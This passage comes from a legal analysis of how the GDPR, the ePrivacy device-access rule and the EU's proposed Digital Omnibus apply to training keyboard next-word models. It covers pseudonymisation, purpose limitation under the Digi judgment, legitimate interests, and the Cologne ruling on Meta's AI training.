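- Comments that express personal opinions relate to their authors, so the EDPS did not have to analyse their content, purpose and effect to show a link.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. They may not be personal for a recipient that cannot reverse the coding and cannot identify people by other means, such as matching the data with other records.
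- The SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on the SRB's own position when it collected the data. The authors were identifiable to the SRB, so it had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could not have identified anyone.

The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does.

A recipient does not have to rule out identification completely. Under the Court's test, as summarised in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, a means of identification does not count if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, because the law prohibits that means or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

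Suppose the company in design B passes updates, without device numbers, to a university that studies training methods. If the university cannot recover names from the updates or match them with other records, they may not be personal data for the university. They remain personal data for the company as long as it can link them to phones, and the company must tell keyboard users about the university.

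The company could try to put itself in the university's position by having an independent organisation remove device numbers before the updates reach its server. A critic might object that the company could release a new version of the keyboard that sent the owner's name, but the company could answer that, under the Court's test, it matters that doing so without consent would be illegal. Its argument would still fail if the updates revealed who wrote the text. The argument also would not cover the training on the phone, because the phone still reads identifiable messages on the company's instructions.

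### Would the Council's exemptions cover training?

The Digital Omnibus would amend the rules on device access and pseudonymisation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position is not law, and the European Parliament will probably adopt its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

The Commission had proposed moving the device rule into the GDPR, as a new Article 88a, for cases where the data are personal and the user is a natural person. Some member states raised serious concerns about the move, while extra exemptions from consent had wider support, according to a February discussion note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The Council's final position deletes Article 88a, keeps Article 5(3) in the ePrivacy Directive and lists six purposes that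 need no consent, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*.

The Council also made the exemption harder to qualify for. The Commission's version required access to be "necessary" for one of the listed purposes, whereas the Council's requires it to be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" one of them. Any later processing of personal data must serve the same purpose. The conditions in the table come from Rijo and Cornelißen, and the last column applies them to design B.

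| Purpose exempt from consent | Main conditions | Would it cover training a shared next-word model? |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitting a communication | Technically necessary for the transmission | No. The company reads the phone to train a model, not to deliver the owner's message. |
| Providing a service the user explicitly requested, including its functions | Solely related to and strictly necessary for that service | Very unlikely. The update also serves other users and the company's next version. |
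| Measuring a service's own audience | Anonymous, aggregated results; no sharing with third parties, combining with outside data or other use | No. Training is another use, even if the server sees only sums. |
| Measuring the audience of media services | Pseudonymised data; no tracking beyond the service | No |
| Technical security | Security of the service or the device | No, though a model that detects malicious software might qualify. |
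| Measuring contextual advertising, which matches the content on display | No profiling; no data from other sites or earlier visits | No |

The list is exhaustive ("limitative" in the Council's text) and does not include training. Anything not on it needs consent or a specific basis in EU or national law, so Design B would still need consent.

The same-purpose condition also prevents a company from extending a consent exemption to model training. If an owner asks the keyboard to copy their personal dictionary to a new phone, for example, the company may read the dictionary without separate consent, because the owner requested the service. It could not rely on the same exemption to train the next model on the dictionary.

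The proposed GDPR article on AI would confirm that companies can use legitimate interests to develop models, but it would not solve the problem either. The Council's May text makes an exception where other laws "explicitly require consent", as Article 5(3) does. A company using design B might be able to rely on legitimate interests for the training, but it would still have to ask the owner for consent before collecting the update.

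The changes would reach users slowly because Article 5(3) is in a directive, so member states would have to amend their own laws. Cornelißen reports that they would have 24 months to do so. Data protection authorities would enforce the rule.

### Pseudonymised updates under the proposed Article 25a

White reported that the Council had kept the GDPR's definition of personal data. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) instead describes the result as "a relative definition of personal data" backed by a new article on pseudonymisation. Both descriptions are fair, because the wording of the definition stays the same but the new Article 25a would write into the GDPR much of the Court's view that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another.

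The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, includes an Article 29a on pseudonymisation. Cornelißen's account of the October version agrees with it on the main points. Under the draft, if pseudonymisation prevents "persons other than the controller" from identifying someone, that person is not identifiable for them. Whether it does so depends on the circumstances and on technical and organisational measures that work in practice. The European Data Protection Board would have to issue an opinion on suitable techniques.

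The article adds two limits. If a recipient passes the data to a third party and "it cannot be ruled out" that the third party could identify people, both the transfer and the third party's later use count as processing personal data. The Commission had wanted the data to become personal only for the third party. Processors also cannot benefit from the article, so an organisation that handles pseudonymised data on a controller's behalf remains subject to the GDPR even if it cannot identify anyone.

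Design B would gain little from this. The company is probably the controller for the training on the phone, so it is not one of the "persons other than the controller" whom the article would help. A cloud provider that it hires to average the updates is a processor and remains covered. The university that receives updates without device numbers could benefit, but only while it keeps them to itself or shares them with others who cannot identify the phone owners either.

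## Purpose limitation and the reuse of data for training

Under design A, a company that collected typed text to suggest words could also use that text to train a chatbot, or a model that it sells to other firms. The GDPR restricts such reuse through its principle of purpose limitation. This principle, unlike the American principle of respect for context, starts from the purpose the company stated when it collected the data.

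### Stating a purpose and keeping to it

Article 5(1)(b) requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers often call these two requirements purpose specification and compatible use.

The leading judgment on purpose limitation is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), known as *Digi*. Under *Digi*, a controller must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data, state them clearly, and choose purposes for which the processing is lawful. The EU's national data protection authorities had already written, in a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, that phrases such as "improving users' experience" or "future research" are usually too vague without more detail.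 "We use the text you type to train the model that suggests your next word" would probably be specific enough, but "We use your data to develop new technologies" would not.

A company has a good reason to describe its purposes broadly. Under *Digi*, compatibility has to be assessed only when the new purpose differs from the original one, so a company that announced model training from the start does not have to show that training is compatible.

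### The Digi case

Digi was one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. In April 2018, after a technical failure affected a server, the company copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a new database to run tests and correct the errors. It then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", someone who looks for security flaws to report them, gained access to Digi's data on about 322,000 people and sent the company one line from the test database as proof. Digi repaired the flaw, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the test database and reported the breach to the Hungarian data protection authority.

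The authority found that Digi had kept the copy for nearly 18 months without any purpose. It ruled that the company had breached purpose limitation and storage limitation, and fined it 100 million forints (about €248,000). Digi challenged the decision, and a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice how the two principles applied to the copy.

Digi had collected the data to conclude and carry out subscription contracts. It argued that the copy served the same purpose because it kept the data accessible until engineers had corrected the errors. The authority regarded testing as a separate purpose. The Court of Justice of the EU held that copying data into a new database is further processing, and compared the purpose of testing with the purpose of running the contracts. By the same reasoning, copying messages from a live service into a training set is further processing.

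The Court nevertheless found a specific link between Digi's two purposes, because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service customers had signed up for. Such tests did not depart from what customers could legitimately expect. The file contained no indication that the data were sensitive, that the copying itself had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, though the Court left the Hungarian judges to check these points.

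The Court ruled against Digi on retention. It held that a company may not keep a test database for longer than the tests and corrections require, and that it made no difference that Digi had kept the copy by oversight. Because the GDPR's principles apply cumulatively, a compatible use can still become unlawful if it goes on too long.

Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that the Budapest court then found the reuse compatible but the retention unlawful. The authority reconsidered the fine in June 2023 and reduced it by only a fifth, to 80 million forints. Its reasons for keeping the rest included the retention of the database, poor encryption and a security flaw that had been publicly known for nine years.

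### The five factors

The Court took its compatibility test from Article 6(4). A controller must apply the test when it wants to use data for a new purpose without the person's consent to that purpose or a suitable law that allows it. The article lists five factors but does not limit the test to them.

1. The link between the old purpose and the new one. In *Digi* the Court looked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link".
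2. The context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned. Recital 50 adds their reasonable expectations about further use. The owner of a phone at least chose the keyboard, but the people the owner writes about have no relationship with the company.
3. The nature of the data. Information about health, religion, criminal convictions and similar matters weighs against reuse. Typed text contains all of these, and a company cannot easily separate them from the rest.
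4. The possible consequences for the people concerned. With a trained model, these include the risk that it will repeat someone's words to a stranger.
5. Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The article assigns no weights to its five factors. According to Halász, the Budapest court thought that satisfying even one might be enough. That view is hard to reconcile with the text, which requires a controller to take all five into account, and a Hungarian judgment does not bind courts in other countries. A company that relied on encryption alone, for example, would be taking a considerable risk.

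### Four uses of the same text

Suppose the company in design A collected text for the sole stated purpose of adapting suggestions to each owner and keeping them the same on the owner's phone and tablet.

Predicting the device owner's next word is the original purpose, so the company does not need to pass the compatibility test. It still has to meet the other data protection principles, including data minimisation.

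Improving the keyboard for everyone is a new purpose, though a close one, because the text would train a shared model that performs the same task in the same product. *Digi* supports the company's case, since correcting errors and improving suggestions both keep a service working well. But Digi ran its tests for the customers whose data it had copied, whereas most of the benefit of a shared model goes to other people. Owners may expect their own keyboard to learn from them, but not strangers' keyboards. The company also has to consider the consequences if a rare phrase, such as a surname followed by the name of an illness, appears as a suggestion on somebody else's phone. Safeguards could decide the matter. A company has a reasonable case if it excludes password fields, removes device numbers and trains only on phrases that many people have typed, and a poor one if it trains on everything.

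Training a general assistant would probably fail the compatibility test in Article 6(4). The test considers the link between purposes, and helping someone type a message has little to do with answering other people's questions. The company might point out that engineers train the assistant largely to predict the next word, as they do the keyboard's model, but that is a similarity of method. Few owners would expect the use, the messages are as private as before, and a large model can memorise passages and repeat them. Safeguards would reduce the risk of memorisation and repetition, but they would not make the two purposes more closely related.

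Selling a trained model is harder to classify, because the buyer does not receive the text. If the company trained the model to sell it, the training was further processing for a purpose remote from the owner's suggestions and would probably fail the compatibility test. If the company lawfully trained the model to improve its keyboard and later sold a copy to an insurer, the answer depends on whether the model contains personal data. If it does not, the sale is not processing of personal data, and purpose limitation does not apply. If someone could extract people's messages from the model, the sale discloses personal data and the company must justify it. The EDPB wrote in a December 2024 opinion that whether such a model is anonymous depends on the individual case.

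A company can still ask for consent to a new use that fails the compatibility test. If the use passes, the company must tell people about the new purpose before starting, under Article 13(3), and consider its legal basis. The proposed GDPR article on AI and legitimate interests would not by itself make an incompatible reuse lawful.

A keyboard company may not be able to use the compatibility test at all. In its 2021 guidance for carmakers, the EDPB took the view that a company cannot rely on Article 6(4) to reuse data that it obtained from a device under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. People consent to that access for a specific purpose, and the board thought that reuse without fresh consent would undermine the protection. The same reasoning covers text uploaded from a phone, so on the board's view a company would need consent to use that text to improve the keyboard for everyone,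 even if the five factors favoured reuse. *Digi* does not contradict the board, because Digi's customers had supplied their data for a subscription contract.

### Research and statistics

Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller follows Article 89(1). That article requires safeguards for people's rights, in particular data minimisation. Researchers who can do their work with data that no longer identify anyone must do so.

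Recital 159 gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work, so companies can qualify. In April, the EDPB (2026) adopted draft guidelines to define the limits. Its June factsheet, *Scientific research* (2026), lists six factors. Researchers should work methodically, follow ethical standards, make their results verifiable, keep their independence, aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and be able to contribute something new to science. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board Releases New Guidelines* (2026), research for profit can qualify, but internal analysis solely for marketing or promoting a product cannot.

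One example in the factsheet resembles the keyboard case. A private research institute lawfully collects social media posts to study how people write a particular dialect, and later wants to use them to develop an app for research on helping people spell that dialect. The EDPB presumes that the second use is compatible, so the institute can skip the Article 6(4) test, but it still needs a legal basis and safeguards.

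It is harder to say whether a company that trains a commercial model can claim the same treatment. Manab (2026), a doctoral researcher in Madrid, objected in *Comment on Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data for Scientific Research* that the draft guidelines do not answer this question. Their only example about AI is a start-up that checks an already trained model for bias. The start-up qualifies because it has trained staff, an ethics review and a plan to publish, and the draft does not require it to show that its commercial interests have no influence on the work.

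Manab also doubted that large-scale training meets the factors. Developers usually collect text in bulk to improve a model's general capabilities, not to test a hypothesis. The firm that trains a model often also sells it, and most developers keep their data and parameters secret. Under the draft, a project is more likely to count as research the more factors it meets, so a company could make up for weak independence with an ethics board. Manab wanted independence to carry particular weight in doubtful cases.

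These objections are convincing for a product team. If the keyboard company trains its next-word model, ships it and publishes nothing, it follows a methodical procedure but contributes nothing to general knowledge. McMahan and colleagues would have a much stronger claim to the exception for their 2017 experiment, because they tested a method against an alternative and published the results. So one company might do nearly the same computation once as research and once as product development, and only the research would benefit from the exception.

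An organisation doing research can also become more commercial. Manab wanted a duty to reassess research status when this happens, and used OpenAI as an example. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, but the principles it published in April 2026 contain no such promise. The existing rule already deals with part of this problem, though regulators would still have to notice the shift. Cuatrecasas' *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* explains that the presumption of compatibility lasts only while the processing remains limited to research, and that a shift to commercial use requires a compatibility assessment.

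Companies might try the exception for statistics instead, since training a next-word model amounts to estimating how often words follow one another. Under Recital 162, the result must be aggregate rather than personal data, and nobody may use it to support decisions about a particular person. A shared keyboard model might meet both conditions if it has not memorised anyone's text. But the recital describes statistical surveys and the production of statistical results, and a component of a commercial product fits that description poorly. If every trained model counted as a statistical result, the exception would cover most machine learning and leave little of the purpose limitation rule.

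The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal could change these limits. It would widen the definition of scientific research and treat research reuse as compatible regardless of the Article 6(4) test. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that large-scale commercial AI development could then benefit from rules meant for science in the public interest. The wider definition is a more serious change than the compatibility rule, because the EDPB already reads the current text as exempting genuine research from the test. In an April 2026 note, the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested a narrower definition that draws on the EDPB's guidelines and includes independence, verifiable results and a contribution to the public interest. A company training a model for its own product would have difficulty meeting those conditions.

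### The argument that the rule cannot fit machine learning

Some critics think purpose limitation is unworkable for any system that learns from large collections of data. Biega and Finck (2021) quote several in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*. Axel Voss and Yann Padova wrote that innovation depends on "allowing data to be processed without a pre-determined purpose", and Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins concluded that Europe would have to abandon the principle.

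The legal scholar Tal Zarsky developed the objection in *Incompatible* (2017), an article about the GDPR and big data, meaning the analysis of very large datasets for patterns that nobody was looking for. The argument runs as follows:

1. The GDPR requires a company to state specific purposes when it collects data and to keep later uses compatible with them.
2. Much of the value of big data comes from uses that nobody had thought of at that point.
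3. The company therefore cannot describe those uses specifically in advance, and a description wide enough to include them would be too vague.
4. Returning to everyone for consent, or monitoring every analysis to keep it within the stated purposes, is expensive and sometimes impossible.
5. Companies must therefore either give up valuable uses or disregard the rule.

Zarsky expected either that much of the GDPR would soon become irrelevant or that it would push companies into less efficient analysis and hold back innovation in Europe without necessarily giving people more privacy.

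The premises about foresight support a weaker conclusion than they seem to. Digi did not plan for a server failure when it signed up its customers, and the Court still accepted the tests. A company can therefore use data in a way it did not foresee, as long as the new use is close enough to the original purpose. Engineers also have to choose what a model will predict before they train it, so a keyboard company knows its purpose by then and can state it. It can also ask phone owners for consent on the screen with little effort.

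The argument is stronger for old data whose owners are hard to reach, and strongest for general-purpose models. Even when training ends, the developer of a general assistant does not know what people will use it for. Describing its purpose as "answering any question" would be accurate but hardly specific.

Biega and Finck accept that reuse can be valuable. For example, recordings from voice-operated devices could train a system that predicts speakers' health. But they also note that analysts can infer political views or personality traits from ordinary records of what people do online, which makes it hard to assess the effects of processing at the start. They argue that this uncertainty is a reason to keep purpose limitation and data minimisation, because the two principles guard against harms that nobody can yet identify and preserve a balance of power between companies and individuals.

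Biega and Finck trace the practical difficulties to other causes. Engineers have no agreed way to measure compliance, and regulators have given them little concrete guidance. Principles can conflict, as when a company deletes the sensitive data it would need to check a system for unfairness. Removing someone's data from a trained model takes substantial resources, and enforcement is weak. Regulators and researchers could reduce all these problems without abandoning purpose limitation. However, much of the technical evidence they collect concerns how much data a system needs, so it is stronger against the claim that machine learning requires unlimited data than against Zarsky's claim about unforeseen uses.

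A company can make a purpose more precise by expressing it as a measurement. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024) interprets purpose limitation as collecting data solely to train a model that performs as well as possible on a clearly defined metric. For the keyboard, the metric could be the share of next words that the model guesses correctly. This helps to determine which data the company needs, but it cannot replace a purpose. A developer of a general assistant could train on the same messages and use the same metric, so the metric would not distinguish a permitted use from a forbidden one.

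### Binding the model to its purpose

The GDPR may leave a company free to reuse an anonymous model however it likes, including by selling it to an insurer. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier proposed a way to close this gap. They would require anyone who trains a model to define its purpose, and would restrict the model to that purpose even if it contained no personal data. Their examples of harmful reuse include scoring insurance risks and screening job applicants.

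The main argument for the proposal is that consent cannot prevent this kind of harm. Suppose an insurer adapts the keyboard model to estimate from a customer's emails whether the customer is depressed. The customer may never have used the keyboard, and the people whose messages trained the model may not be affected. Their consent to the training, or later objection to it, does not protect the customer. The GDPR applies when the insurer analyses the emails, but by then the insurer already has the model.

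The proposal raises Zarsky's problem again, this time for models, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to be bound to. A strict version would rule such models out, and a lenient one would allow a purpose so broad that it restricted nothing. The proposal would also be hard to enforce once a developer had published a model's parameters for download. It suits narrow models much better. A next-word model has an obvious purpose, and a contract or licence could already prohibit a buyer from using it for anything else.

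### What training on the phone changes

Under design B the company never holds the text, so an engineer cannot copy messages for another project, and the company cannot sell them or accidentally keep them on a server for 18 months. Federated learning therefore prevents the reuse of text on the server more reliably than a written policy does.

It does not prevent reuse of the model. The company holds the full shared model and can build it into another product, develop it further or sell it, as it could under design A.

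The company can also send the phones a new training task. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz et al., 2019) describes a system at Google in which the server sends each selected phone a plan containing the computation and instructions for running it. The same system could deliver a plan with a different purpose. The phones might train a model to predict the next word one week, then use the same messages the next week to train a model that predicts whether someone is about to change jobs.

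Purpose limitation applies to the new task because the company is very likely the controller for the training on the phone. If the task uses text that the keyboard saved for next-word training, that use is further processing under *Digi*, and predicting job changes would almost certainly fail the Article 6(4) test. If the task uses data that the keyboard never saved, such as the owner's photos, the company is making a new collection of data and must state a purpose for it. In both cases, the rule on device access requires consent before the phone sends back an update.

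A breach would be harder for outsiders to detect than under design A. A hacker could find Digi's test database, and the authority could investigate it. A task that ran on phones overnight might leave only a changed model and an entry in a company log. Bonawitz and colleagues reported that Google's system accepted only plans built from auditable code that other engineers had reviewed, which is a useful but internal check. A company could also add a check on the phone by having the keyboard hold a list of permitted purposes, refuse any plan outside it and show the owner which tasks had run. The company could still alter the list in a software update, but a regulator could compare each version with the privacy notice.

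Under design C the company receives neither the text nor the adapted model, so it has nothing to reuse. Purpose limitation would become relevant if the company counted as a controller and released a new version of its software that used the adapted model for another purpose, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

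## Consent, legitimate interests and the proposed AI article

Improving next-word suggestions is a specific and obvious purpose for a keyboard company, but the company still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR before it processes anyone's text for it. Its realistic choices are consent and legitimate interests. It could hardly argue that training is necessary for its contract with the phone's owner, because the keyboard already works with its current model.

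### What consent covers

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of agreement. The company must ask about training separately from its general terms, and the owner must actively agree, for example by turning on a switch. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Under Article 7, consent is suspect if a company makes a service depend on processing that the service does not need. For example, consent would probably be invalid if a keyboard stopped working for everyone who refused to upload text.

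Withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful, but the company must stop using that person's text. A company that relies on consent also cannot use the text of anyone who ignores the consent request, which is the main commercial reason to prefer legitimate interests. Under legitimate interests, the company can start with everyone's data and remove the data of people who object.

The device owner's consent also does not cover other people the owner writes about. If the owner types "Anna's biopsy is on Friday", the sentence is Anna's personal data as well as the owner's. Anna has not consented and the owner cannot consent for her, so the company needs another legal basis for using her data. In practice that basis is legitimate interests, even if all the company's customers have consented.

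### How necessity limits the data

Consent is the only one of the six legal bases that does not require the processing to be necessary. The other five cover only the processing needed for their purpose. If text from 10,000 phones produced as good a keyboard model as text from a million, legitimate interests would not cover processing the text from the other 990,000.

The Court of Justice explained necessity in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a German dispute over Facebook's collection of data from other services and websites. Processing is necessary only if the company cannot reasonably achieve its interest "just as effectively" by means that intrude less on people's rights, and necessity must be examined together with data minimisation. Under this test, a company can reject a less intrusive method that produces a useless model, but it is less clear whether it can reject one that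 produces a slightly worse model or costs more to run.

Asking people for consent can be the less intrusive method. A 2024 case concerned the Dutch tennis association, which had sold members' contact details to sponsors without the members' consent. The Court accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, but pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. A keyboard company can also ask its customers, since it can show them a request on screen. A company that collects text from public websites usually cannot reach the people who wrote it.

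### The test for AI models

In December 2024 the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024, at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises many large technology companies in Europe. The board confirmed that a company can rely on legitimate interests to develop and deploy AI models, with no need to try consent first. It must pass all three steps of the test:

1. Interest. The company must pursue an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real, not speculative. The board's examples include developing a conversational assistant and detecting fraud.
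2. Necessity. The processing must serve that interest, and no less intrusive way of pursuing it may be reasonably available. If a model trained without personal data would do, training on personal data is unnecessary. The volume of data counts too.
3. Balancing. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

Balancing depends on the nature of the data, the consequences for people and what they could reasonably expect. Their relationship with the company and whether the data were public also matter. The board warned that a privacy notice does not by itself create an expectation. Companies can shift the balance with safeguards, such as removing names, waiting between collecting data and training on them, or letting people opt out beforehand without giving a reason. These safeguards count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

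The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in July for public consultation, keep the same three conditions. They concern text taken from the internet, but several of the recommended measures would also suit a keyboard. A developer should consider synthetic data before using real data, define precisely what it will collect, and filter out unwanted categories. After collection, it can apply syntax-based filters, which catch anything that looks like an email address or a card number. A phone could run the same filters before any text left it.

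### The test applied to the keyboard

In design A, the interest passes easily. Better suggestions are a lawful and concrete aim, and the company can state it in a sentence.

Necessity is much harder to show, because federated learning pursues the same aim without collecting the text. McMahan and colleagues found it almost as accurate as central training on images, but that does not show the same holds for a keyboard. The company might show that central training works much better on typed text, or that it cannot find errors in a model whose training examples it never sees, but it would need measurements to do so. Even then, it could not justify uploading everything users type, including passwords.

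The balance of interests also weighs against design A. The text is private, much of it concerns people who never chose to use the keyboard, and few owners expect a company to read their messages to friends. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court doubted that "product improvement" could override users' rights, given the scale of Facebook's processing and its impact on users. Design A therefore needs the owner's consent, and has at best a weak argument for processing other people's data.

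In design B, the company can argue that it has already chosen the less intrusive method. Local personalisation is even less intrusive, but it serves the interest less effectively because it does not produce a shared model. The necessity test still limits how many phones and what kinds of text the company can use. Training on ten years of saved messages would be difficult to justify if recent messages gave the same result.

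The balance is closer in design B. The text stays on the phone, and the main remaining risk is that someone could reconstruct part of it from an update or from the finished model. The company could reduce that risk by encrypting updates so that its server can decrypt only their sum, and it could let owners turn training off. With these measures, legitimate interests would be a reasonable basis for the training. The device-access rule would still require the owner's consent before an update leaves the phone, so the legal basis for training matters most for people like Anna.

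### One sensitive message is enough

The Article 9 ban on processing sensitive data still applies to a company that relies on legitimate interests, and the 2023 Meta ruling made the ban very wide. If a company collects a mixed set of data as a block and cannot separate the sensitive items at collection, the ban applies if the set contains even one such item, whether or not the company wanted the information.

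Typed text from thousands of phones is certain to mention illnesses. Explicit consent can cover what owners write about themselves, but not what they write about others, such as the sentence about Anna's biopsy. The GDPR also has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public", but Anna has published nothing. Read strictly, the ban on processing sensitive data prohibits design A unless the company filters the text extremely well. The ban is also a problem for design B if the company is the controller for the training on the phone. Developers who train on web pages or social media posts face the same difficulty, which a German court considered in 2025.

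### The Cologne ruling on Meta

Meta planned to start training AI models on 27 May 2025 with posts that adult users in the EU had made public on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on legitimate interests and offered users a form for objecting. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia, applied for an urgent injunction. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day.

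The court followed the three steps of the EDPB's opinion. It accepted that developing AI was a legitimate interest. On necessity, it found that training needs large amounts of data, that Meta could not reliably anonymise them completely, and that no equally effective but milder method was available. On balancing, the judges gave weight to several facts:

- Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could also find.
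- It had announced its plans in 2024 and informed users through its apps and, where possible, by other means.
- Users could prevent the training by objecting or by making their posts private.
- The training data would not include direct identifiers such as a user's name, email address or postal address.

The judges acknowledged that the posts would include sensitive data and information about people without accounts, some of them children. They considered that users who posted about their own health had made that information public themselves. For third parties, the court relied on case law on search engines, under which the ban on processing sensitive data takes effect once the person affected asks for removal. It therefore concluded that Meta did not breach Article 9 until such a person asked for their data to be removed.

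This is the weakest part of the ruling. A search engine indexes pages that others have published and could not operate if it had to check each one beforehand, whereas Meta was choosing material for its own product. A person whose illness appears in somebody else's post may not know there is anything to object to. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 judgment against Meta, under which one sensitive item in a block of data is enough to trigger the ban on processing sensitive data.

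The finding on necessity is also open to question. Training a model may require a great many posts, but not necessarily those of every adult who has not objected. After the ruling, Verbraucherzentrale NRW said it still doubted that the training was lawful.

The court also rejected an argument under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest platforms combine data across their services. It held that putting posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training set did not combine data about any particular user. It reached this conclusion without the European Commission's view or any precedent. The judges ruled in summary proceedings without referring any question to the Court of Justice, and German law allows no further appeal. The ruling carries less authority than a judgment after a full trial.

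Regulators nevertheless took a similar position. The Irish authority had already decided not to stop Meta's training, but required the company to report on how well its safeguards worked. The Hamburg authority dropped its urgent procedure against the training within days of the ruling. In June 2025 the French regulator, the CNIL, published recommendations that also accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI development, subject to safeguards. In August the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig dismissed a similar application from a Dutch foundation because it was not urgent, which left the Cologne court's answers to the main legal questions in place.

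A company using design A would gain little from the Cologne ruling. Private messages do not appear in search results, and a correspondent cannot protect them by making them private, since they already are.

### Article 88c and its return

The Commission wanted to settle the question in legislation, and its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 added a new Article 88c to the GDPR. Controllers could rely on legitimate interests "where appropriate" if the processing was necessary for their interests in developing or operating an AI system or model, except where a law explicitly required consent. They still had to balance those interests against people's rights. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, they also had to demonstrate data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object.

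In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS issued a joint opinion on the Omnibus. They favoured the AI article provided it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service. The member states' second draft, dated 15 April under the Cypriot presidency, deleted the article.

The presidency gave its reasons in a note that the Council of the EU circulated two days later. It argued that the article would add no legal certainty, because data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers could rely on legitimate interests. The article would also single out one technology, whereas the GDPR applies to any technology, and it might suggest that one legal basis ranked above the others. An unconditional right to object could be hard to implement in AI systems. The presidency also observed that the GDPR names direct marketing and network security as possible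 legitimate interests only in its recitals.

A draft of 21 May revived the idea, with new language suggesting that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests (Tar and Newman, 2026, *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*). But in September the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) still treated the removal of Article 88c as one of the drafts' most damaging changes and made restoring the article its first demand.

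Ireland took over the presidency in July, and its draft, which leaked in September, restored the article as Article 88bis. ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the Irish text had dropped the Commission's safeguards, including the exclusion for children. The next draft added a reference to the right to object. On 21 October the member states adopted Article 88bis as part of their negotiating position.

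| | GDPR today | Commission's Article 88c | Council's Article 88bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May AI training rely on legitimate interests? | Yes, in the EDPB's view, case by case | Yes, "where appropriate" | Yes |
| Must the company balance interests? | Yes | Yes | Yes, because Article 6(1)(f) requires it |
| Can people object? | Yes, but the company may continue if it has compelling grounds | Yes, unconditionally | As today |
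| Are there AI-specific duties on minimisation and transparency? | No | Yes | No, only a reference to general safeguards |

### The case for legal certainty

CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, makes the best case for the Commission's article in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026). It argues that doubt about the legal basis has held back AI development in Europe, and that Article 88c would confirm that consent is not the only basis for training at scale. It also argues that the interests of users and developers often coincide, for instance when varied data make a model work better for people poorly represented in earlier training sets. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were among the project's supporters, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the report's contents.

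CERRE also criticised the drafting. "Where appropriate" is ambiguous, the "operation" of an AI system is undefined, and the article left out the interests of third parties, which the existing legal basis includes. Member states could also bring back a consent requirement through national law, so a company might face different rules in different countries, which the article was meant to prevent.

The proposed article would add only limited legal certainty, because it would settle the easiest step of the legitimate interests test. Regulators and the Cologne court already accept that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. The disputes are about how much data a developer needs and whose interests prevail, and neither the Commission's version of the article nor the Council's would resolve them. Small companies would still find an article in the GDPR easier to rely on than a board's opinion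 and one ruling in urgent proceedings.

### How far noyb's claim holds

The strongest opposition came from noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation founded by Max Schrems. noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the Council agreed its position, called Article 88bis "digital expropriation". It claimed large technology companies could use all the personal data they had ever collected "with virtually no restrictions", provided they did so in the context of AI. An earlier statement on the leaked draft, noyb's *KI* (2026), argued that companies would no longer need to balance interests in each case.

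According to Cornelißen, Article 88bis of the Council's text allows processing on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), so the necessity and balancing tests still apply. Safeguards and the right to object apply to all AI processing, whichever legal basis the company uses. The article does not replace the Article 5 principles or the consent rule for device access, so a company could not use it to upload everything its customers type.

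noyb is right about the safeguards, however. The Council's text refers to Article 21, on the right to object, and Article 24, on technical and organisational measures, and companies relying on legitimate interests must follow both already. The Commission's version would have given people more, because anyone could have refused without a reason. Under Article 21 a person must point to their own particular situation, and the company can continue if it shows compelling grounds that override the objection.

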